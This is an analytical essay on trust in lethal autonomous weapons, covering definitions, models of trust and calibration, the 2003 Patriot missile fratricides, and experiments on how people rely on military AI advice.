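# Trust in lethal autonomous weapon systems

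## What an autonomous weapon is, and what trusting one means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O’Neill (2022) note that most missile-defence systems can detect and destroy an incoming missile without human intervention. A crew switches the system on and sets the conditions for its use. When the radar then picks up an object, software compares its speed and course with those of a missile, and the weapon fires if they match. Nobody approves each shot, because there may be only seconds to fire.

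Remote control does not make a weapon autonomous. The pilot of an armed drone may sit thousands of kilometres from the target, but still watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon if its crew sent it into an area with a stored description of enemy tanks and left it to find and hit them.

A decision-support system only proposes targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. This is the usual case of a "human in the loop", meaning the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. Much missile defence works this way.

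The border between decision support and autonomy is the soft one. Balis and O’Neill ask whether a human decision to kill, reached on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted, contains more human agency than an attack that a machine carries out alone. The person who approves sees what the software passes on and does not see what it left out. Worries of this sort lie behind the demand for "meaningful human control", which many campaigners and some states make: people should understand and foresee what a weapon does and be able to stop it, beyond formally approving it. (American policy prefers a looser phrase about appropriate human judgment.)

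*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on these weapons, reports that states had not agreed on a definition of them and lists this among the obstacles to controlling them. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, includes anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, whose only "selection" is a trigger mechanism. The British Ministry of Defence, as quoted by Krause (2021) in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, requires an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction". A mine plainly fails that test and a missile battery probably does too, so under the British definition autonomous weapons are mostly still to come, while under Al Qubaisi's they have existed as long as landmines. Krause avoids choosing between such definitions by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends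 on the command relationship between operator and machine, the kind of decision that people hand over, and how mature and reliable the technology is. For questions of trust, the broad definition seems more useful, because people depend even on a crude weapon that fires by itself.

### Who has to trust it, and to do what

In *Human and Machine Trust Considerations, Concerns and Constraints for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lailari (2021) suggested that trust could be the hardest technological challenge in this field because so many parties have to trust the algorithms, including the operator, the military, the defence industry, politicians and the public. Lailari added that all of them must also trust the system to follow ethical and legal rules. In a longer report from the same year, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Lailari did not advocate a ban and looked for workable legal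 and operational conditions.

Trusting a weapon's algorithms to work is different from trusting the weapon to follow the rules. A drone that recognises and hits a tank every time works perfectly in technical terms, but if the tank is parked beside a full hospital, the attack may still be a crime.

Three rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, so each attack calls for a judgment. Precautions require attackers to take all feasible care to check the target, to choose the weapon and the moment that endanger civilians least, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An earlier step is the weapon review, in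 which a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use a new weapon at all.

These rules bind people, so "the system follows the law" is ambiguous shorthand. It can mean that the software makes the judgments the law calls for, or that the weapon behaves predictably enough for the commander who launches it to make those judgments beforehand. The second meaning requires much less of the software and rather more of the commander.

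Balis and O'Neill consider nearly the same groups (operators, commanders, political leaders and the public) and sort them into three levels. Society has to allow the use of AI in a given role, the organisation has to sanction it, and the individual has to be willing to work with it. All of this falls under what they call deployment trust, or trust in the purpose for which a military uses AI. It is one of five "trust points". The others are trust in the data that go into a system, in how the system processes them, in the outputs, and in the surrounding organisation, meaning its headquarters, command structure and checks.

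They describe the five as multiplicative, so if trust at any one point is zero, overall trust is zero. Taken literally, eight-tenths of full trust at every point would give only about a third overall (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they attach no scale and measure nothing, so the multiplication is best read as a warning that excellent data cannot make up for a purpose the public rejects.

The two schemes treat industry differently. Lailari puts the defence industry among those who must do the trusting, while in the RUSI paper Balis and O'Neill mostly treat suppliers as people whom others trust. They report that British users have high confidence in their present decision-support tools, partly because the algorithms are simple and partly because the users know the developers, or know someone who does. In their best example, which does not involve AI, French parachute regiments lost confidence when the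 army brought in machines to pack parachutes. The army helped to restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Suppliers can also withhold trust from their customers. Balis and O'Neill cite Google, whose employees forced the company out of a military contract in 2018.

The RUSI scheme may not fully carry over to weapons, because it deals with AI in command and decision-making and expressly leaves the ethical and legal questions to others. It also builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and its premise that trust is essential to adoption suits suppliers' interests.

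### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Neither list settles when trusting would be a mistake. For that, three things that everyday speech runs together have to come apart.

The most widely used account of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Being willing to take a risk is separate from taking it. In this model, trust grows out of a person's general readiness to trust and three perceived qualities of the other party: ability in the matter at hand, benevolence towards the person who trusts, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that this person accepts. Predictability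 alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they don't risk bringing any.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They treat trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. Another may doubt it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice or, in an army, because of an order. A log of button presses is therefore good evidence of reliance but rather poor evidence of trust.

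People who trust automation are not necessarily poor supervisors of it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected. One experiment is weak evidence, but this one counts against the assumption that sceptical operators are vigilant.

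Trustworthiness, finally, belongs to the system or to the people who field it. It is whatever would justify the trust. Lee and See sort the relevant information under three headings that roughly track ability, integrity and benevolence:

- performance: what the automation does, and how reliably;
- process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation;
- purpose: why the designers built it, and whether its users stay within that intention.

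For weapons, trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something when failure would do harm and nobody can rule it out. Reliance is acting on the machine's output, whatever one feels about it. Trustworthiness is what would make the dependence reasonable, but it does not determine whether the public trusts a weapon or whether a crew relies on it.

### Calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is rejecting it when it would help. Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

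Two psychological tendencies push people towards these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even against contrary evidence or one's own judgment, and the Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 are its best-known military test case. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even where it does better than people. (Cools and Maathuis use "automation bias" for over-trust and under-trust alike, which blurs a useful distinction.)

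| | People rely on it heavily | People rely on it little |
|---|---|---|
| **The system performs well in these conditions** | Appropriate use: the battery stops real missiles | Disuse: the crew overrides correct warnings, and missiles get through |
| **The system performs badly in these conditions** | Misuse: the crew lets it fire on friendly or civilian aircraft | Appropriate caution: the crew checks every alarm or switches the system off |

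Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand, and calibrated trust tends to keep people in the top left and bottom right cells. More trust is therefore not always better, because in the bottom row it can get people killed.

The words "in these conditions" matter because the same weapon's alarms can be reliable in one place and mostly false in another. Suppose a battery recognises every hostile missile but also marks one friendly aircraft in a hundred as hostile, a false positive rate of 1%. Over a stretch of front with 50 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft, practically every alarm is genuine. If the same battery moves to a place where 1,000 friendly aircraft pass for each hostile missile, about ten alarms in eleven will be for friendly aircraft. The battery works as it did before, but a crew that still trusts it as much has moved from the top row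 of the table to the bottom one.

The crew's trust would need what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A crew might reasonably trust the battery's tracking but distrust its identification, or trust both at sea but neither near an airport.

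The machine's own estimate of its confidence may not help an operator judge how much to trust it. Balis and O'Neill cite a December 2021 report about a US Air Force targeting program that estimated its own success rate at 90%, when the true figure was closer to 25%. An operator who relied on that estimate would have trusted the program too much, and their temperament would not have been to blame.

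Organisations can be badly calibrated as well, through the freedom they grant a system. Krause describes a trade-off for designers here. If a machine of limited ability gets wide latitude to decide, the result is over-trust; if a capable one gets very little, the result is under-reliance and missed opportunities. NASA, in an example from Balis and O’Neill, under-used the autonomy of its early Mars rovers for fear of what a failure would mean, and had large teams of engineers manage them in detail. That was disuse as a matter of policy, and no individual operator could have corrected it. (With one rover and no repair shop within reach, it may also have been sensible.)

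### Is "trust" the right word?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine at all. A friend or a doctor can betray our trust, but a missile battery can only fail, because it has no intentions towards anyone. On this view, people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge, and saying that they trust it wrongly implies that it has goodwill. Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, goes further and argues that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and the rest of us can hold people to account when it fails. Those who object to the word can also appeal to the standard definition of trust, which Mayer and his co-authors restricted to a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition. Of their three qualities, only ability literally fits a weapon.

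Defenders of the word "trust" mostly concede the point about motives but deny that it matters. Balis and O'Neill adapt the term so that it requires only positive expectations of a system's behaviour, whether or not the system has intentions. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, discusses a model in which the user trusts the AI to keep a "contract", which means doing the particular thing the user depends on it to do. Such trust is warranted when it matches what the AI can actually do. Lee and See make a better argument, based on evidence that people react to machines in some of the ways they react to colleagues. People would still have the resulting attitude if the manuals dropped the word, and many studies find that it can be measured and helps to predict whether they will use the machine.

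The restriction in the 1995 definition is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on perception. A soldier who has come to think of a drone as a teammate satisfies it, even if the soldier is wrong about the drone. The objection is therefore useful mainly as a warning that the word "trust" may encourage people to credit a weapon with loyalty or conscience, and then to supervise it less.

Benevolence and integrity are qualities of people, but they still bear on trust in a weapon. Krause observes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. Cools and Maathuis present a binary choice between seeing the weapon as a tool, for which reliability and predictability suffice, and seeing it as a moral agent, for which the threshold is higher. The choice looks less stark when the people are considered too, because one can hold that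 the weapon is only a tool and still ask moral questions of those who build and deploy it.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian military documents, makes a political criticism of how they discuss trust. It grants that trust is a real concern, but argues that the documents treat it as a resource for getting autonomous technology into service. A US advisory board wrote in 2016 that trust was central to the wider adoption of autonomy. Britain's defence AI strategy of 2022 called trust a "cross-cutting enabler" of large-scale use, and the Royal Australian Navy declared in 2019 that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". Several of the documents add that adversaries will be less scrupulous. The study argues that the effort to build trustworthy weapons crowds out the political questions of whom they will be used against, where and for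 what purpose.

The quotations support much of this criticism, with two reservations. The study focused on documents that use the language of trust prominently, so the prominence of that language in them is unsurprising. The study also acknowledges that it has not traced any effect on military practice or policy decisions, so it shows that people talk this way but leaves open how much such talk has sped up either one.

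Militaries have a fair answer to this criticism where it concerns performance. Some of the same documents call for trust in proportion to what a system can do, and the British ones use the term "justified trust", which the Ministry of Defence has to earn by demonstrating that its systems are trustworthy. According to *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to the ethics of military AI, the ministry's AI rules, JSP 936, require continuous assessment of a system throughout its life. An institution that wanted only to hurry weapons into service would have little reason to bind itself to that. Continuous assessment can show how often a weapon misidentifies a vehicle, but it has no bearing on whom a government sends the weapon against, so the criticism still stands on that point.

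## The Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that entered service in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard, and the pilot of a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot radar. The crews were in much the same position as the hypothetical battery in the false-alarm calculation above. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, and their system was set up for heavy missile attack.

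### What the machine decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a "track", a running record of where the object is and how it moves. It compares the track with stored criteria and gives the object a label such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions, so that label indicates an attack on the battery itself.

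Part of the comparison depends on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends out a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British board of inquiry reports that the Patriot software treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. But a friendly aircraft also fails to reply if its IFF equipment has lost power.

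After the label appears, an operator must authorise each shot if the system is in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

The Patriot's automatic mode leaves the crew little to do except stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence how the software conducts an engagement. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely. The army still had good reason to use automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and the engagement is too complicated, for people to control each step.

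The crew can also set the launchers to "standby", which prevents them from firing, or to "ready". In automatic mode, a launcher set to ready can fire at anything the software has already labelled a threat.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. British records give the date as 22 March because it was still the 22nd in London.

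The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the object by IFF but got no reply. They had few other ways to check, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters, only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own.

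Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator accepted the label and authorised the shot. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles.

The British board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat.
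- The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label.
- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to shoot early, and the training dealt with generic threats rather than false alarms.
- The battery was cut off from the wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
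- The Tornado's own encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, had a fault of which its crew was unaware.
- The planners of the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.
- The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

### The F-16

About a day later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, and nobody died. The incident happened on 24 or 25 March. Scharre places it on the day after the Tornado's loss but dates that loss to 24 March.

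The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the US defence secretary, reported that the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not describe what the battery's crew saw, what they could have checked or how long they had. The board counted no Patriot shot in this incident, so it was the pilot who acted on a false identification.

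### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered the launchers onto standby. They wanted each target checked again before any missile was fired, but left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

A track labelled as a ballistic missile then appeared. In Hawley's account, the officer who directed the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher did so. The officer either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, likewise reported that the system fired a few seconds after the operator's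 order. That left almost no time to notice the mistake, although an operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile, but Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight.

The accounts disagree about what the track was. Hawley writes that it was a ghost produced by electromagnetic interference between radars, and that the missile flew towards this nonexistent target, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and found the F/A-18. CNA reported that the track was the aircraft itself, which the software had mislabelled as a ballistic missile heading for an area the battalion was defending. An American early-warning aircraft had already reported the F/A-18 as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched that report to its own track, which it listed as unknown. The operator had not been following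 the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order.

The Defense Science Board describes the case much as CNA does, but its account is not independent confirmation, because Larry Lewis, whose CNA research the later report draws on, had briefed the board. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command center all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, which could fit either CNA's version or Hawley's. The difference matters for judging the crew. If CNA is right, anyone who looked could have seen a friendly identification, whereas if Hawley is right, the track belonged to no aircraft. In that case, the check most likely to have saved the pilot was to ask which mode the batteries were in.

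### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war, a ratio it gave as 4,000 friendly to one enemy. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, roughly 40 of them American. If every flight had passed before every battery, there would have been about 2.5 million occasions on which a battery could mislabel a friendly aircraft. The board put the possible number of such occasions "in the millions" and pointed out that even very unlikely failures could then result in a shooting.

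Two wrongful shots are very few relative to those encounters, but they were a large share of the shots the Patriots fired. Scharre counts eleven engagements in the whole campaign, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft, a rate that army investigators called unacceptable. For a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, this rate is more useful than the rate per encounter, though it leaves out any false alarms on which nobody fired.

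In ten of the eleven engagements, the Patriot had labeled the target a ballistic missile. The label was right nine times and wrong once, when the target was the F/A-18. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In the other engagement, the Patriot had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews no reason to trust its other labels as much.

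The board called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but concluded that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to this war. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

### Hawley and the ignored warnings

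Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, was the technical lead of the army's study of how human performance contributed to the shootings. He considered them "incidents waiting to happen" and traced their causes back decades.

Between the late 1970s and 1984, Hawley worked on studies of the Patriot, which suggested that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats. The software was "brittle", meaning that it handled clear cases well enough but coped badly with unusual or ambiguous ones. The army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, however, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the army was very pleased with the system, though whether the Patriots hit many Scuds is bitterly disputed. Hawley wrote a paper in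 1992 warning of trouble and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training. He says he failed to persuade them. The army then reduced its crews' experience and training, and it did not act when later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident.

The British and American inquiries support the part of this account that concerns training. The Ministry of Defence summary describes crews trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the Defense Science Board found much the same. An internal army investigation, which Scharre quotes, criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The investigators shared evidence, so their findings are not independent. But the army was criticising its own training, so it was probably not exaggerating.

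The evidence for ignored warnings is more mixed. Scharre notes that batteries in training had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. We depend mainly on Hawley for the 1992 paper, which remained unpublished until after the war. He reports an army investigator's remark that the paper had predicted everything, but he also concedes that specialists in his field can predict kinds of error much better than their timing or number. Such a warning is useful to a designer, but a commander in 2003 would have found it hard to know how much weight to give it.

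Hawley also argues that people are very poor at supervising automated systems, even with the best intentions. In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air defence school asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who control a system by hand keep track of the situation because their work depends on it. When the system is automated, they have less to do and more indicators to follow, and most of what they see confirms that the machine is right, so checking begins to feel like wasted effort. When something odd does happen, they are slower to notice it and must work out what is going on before they can decide whether to intervene. Hawley adds that operators lose the skills they no longer practise, so automation can increase the need for training. He concludes that a machine with a badly trained crew is in practice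 fully automatic.

### Would better crews have made the same mistake?

Technical failures can explain the shooting down of the Tornado with little reference to psychology. The Patriot crew asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer. The British board believed the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's IFF that gave the airmen no warning. This is an inference from thin evidence, because the board found no firm sign that the IFF had replied to anyone during the mission. Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* records that the inquiry waited for a technical study of the IFF and had difficulty getting American data in a usable format. The board was clear, however, that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the mislabelling of the aircraft and the shot. A working data link would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly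 aircraft with broken IFF.

On this view, a better crew would also have fired after watching the same symbol for a minute. The finding that two batteries and a command center all misidentified the F/A-18 supports this view, because three simultaneous errors are hard to attribute to one careless operator.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could also have waited. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the board thought that if they had, the software would probably have changed the aircraft's label as its path changed. Waiting is a lot to ask of people who think a missile is about to hit them, but it is more reasonable if they have been trained to recognise false alarms and know which missiles the enemy has. This crew's training had concentrated on neither. Different training might therefore have saved the aircraft, while the crew's general competence may have made little difference.

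The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example of automation bias than commonly thought, because no published finding shows that the Patriot crew doubted the system's label or had evidence against it. The lack of an IFF response seemed to confirm the label. Those who trusted too much were mainly the people who wrote the doctrine, who knew or could have known that IFF was unreliable. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the term better if CNA's version is correct, because the operator then had contrary information available and did not look at it. If Hawley's version is correct, the error was mostly confusion about the mode.

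The equipment failures do not excuse the training either. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. The military already knew that IFF performed poorly, and a crew that knew this would have had good reason to treat a missing IFF reply as weak evidence of a threat. The army had instead taught its crews to trust the system's classification, which depended partly on that missing reply.

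### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, quickly barred them from firing without its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so in Hawley's judgment the decision took the Patriot out of combat. The effect on missile defence was never tested, because no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

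The British recommendations dealt mainly with identification. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted repairs to Mode 4 and better sharing of data between air defence systems. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give Patriot operators more control.

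Scharre and Hawley disagree about whether the army solved the training problem. Scharre stated in a 2016 footnote that the army had corrected the faults in both the system and operator training. Hawley's report, published a year later with a preface by Scharre, is less reassuring. He credits the army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to decisions to fire, and using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the system's labels. But he says the army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved operators on before they were truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had not been prepared for.

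Hawley had spent his career arguing for better training, so he had some stake in finding the existing training inadequate. But he gives specific reasons and cites test results, while Scharre offers a single sentence, so Hawley's account is more convincing for 2017. He was not against automation, since he thought a crew that kept interfering could be overwhelmed by a mass of incoming missiles. He advised that crews learn from experience, one kind of situation at a time, when to let the machine work and when to check it. By then, though, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone whose job is to supervise such a machine.

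## Experiments on how operators and officers rely on military AI

We cannot tell from the Patriot shootings how much the crews' trust mattered, because equipment also failed and we know little about what the operators believed at the time. Experiments can separate the effect of trust from that of equipment failure, because researchers choose what the machine advises, know the right answer, and can ask people for their own judgment before the advice arrives. But nobody in an experiment is in danger, and many participants have never served in the military.

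### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave people a hard memory task and a robot partner whose advice was worthless (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). They ran the experiment once with 135 undergraduates, who took part for course credit, and again online with 423 people in the United States, who were paid $4.50 each.

Each participant accompanied a self-piloting drone to 12 destinations. At each one, the participant saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Half were marked with a tick for enemies and half with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said which mark it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and the robot repeated its opinion. The participant then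 fired a missile or withdrew.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. In the scenario, any enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot said that it could process such images but might be wrong, and that the decisions were up to the human. It agreed with the participant in a practice round. In the real rounds it disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether any answer was correct.

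| | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the first answer after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answer was correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These percentages are shares of decisions, so they don't show whether most people gave way sometimes or a smaller number gave way nearly always. The advice greatly reduced accuracy. When the robot disagreed, the students' final decisions were little better than a coin toss, and the online group's were worse. Neither the robot's agreement nor its disagreement contained any information, but its agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

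The students who listened to the robot would have had difficulty telling from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they could have. If the robot had been right 72% of the time, as the students were, and its errors had been independent of theirs, the two would have agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong. That is about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60), or about seven rounds in twelve. The real robot agreed in six, and a difference of one round is too small to distinguish a competent partner from a random one.

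The error seems to lie earlier, in what people assumed about the robot. The online group rated its ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85, though they had seen no evidence that it was good at the task. In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. People also switched mainly when they were unsure. Students who kept their answers had begun with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. Switching is sensible for someone who doubts their own memory and believes their partner is better, so the participants' trust was badly calibrated, but they weren't obeying blindly.

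People who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the robot could talk people out of an attack more easily than into one.

The robot's appearance had little effect. A life-size humanoid in the room influenced the students no more than a projection of it did. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts in a text box. Conversation may have added a few percentage points, but the human shape added nothing measurable, so removing the face and voice from military software would leave most of the robot's influence in place.

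The experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people deferred because the advice came from a machine or would have deferred to anyone who offered a second opinion.

### Machine advice against human advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, included that comparison. In 2022 they tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

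Participants looked at an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip, and the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its identification was correct.

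Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to reject its advice, people who know a little to trust it too much (automation bias), and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. The results broadly matched. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, automation bias appeared among those with a little more, and it levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

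The evidence for the top of the curve is weaker than it sounds. "Background" was an index of how much people had heard about AI, how much they had used it or programmed, and how they answered two factual quiz questions. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz correctly, so the high scorers were mostly people who had heard of AI and used it, and very few had shown that they understood it. The study also did not assign background at random, so some other trait may explain why the high scorers behaved differently, and a training course might not move anyone along the curve. The answers date from 2022, when hardly anyone had talked to a chatbot like today's.

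### The same test at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary citizens could fairly stand in for the junior personnel who would do this sort of work. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, checked this by giving the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

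In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, cadets were less likely than civilians to follow a wrong AI recommendation (8.3% versus 18.2%, as estimated by a statistical model). Both the cadets and the young civilians switched their answers about as often on a human's advice as on an AI's, and the tiny differences were not statistically significant. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague.

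The cadets did respond to the adviser's supposed testing record. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on better-tested systems is a good habit. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were responding to a description that didn't reflect any real difference in accuracy. The habit is fine when such descriptions are accurate, but an army that overstates how well it has tested a system could probably mislead these cadets more easily than it could mislead the civilians.

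Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 44–45% of rounds, far more often than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because the "averse" rounds seem to include many in which the cadet was already right and the AI merely agreed. Kahn and colleagues counted every case in which someone did not switch after correct advice, and they say that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds of AI advice in all. The analysis contains 516, about twice as many as one would expect if only contradictions counted. Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

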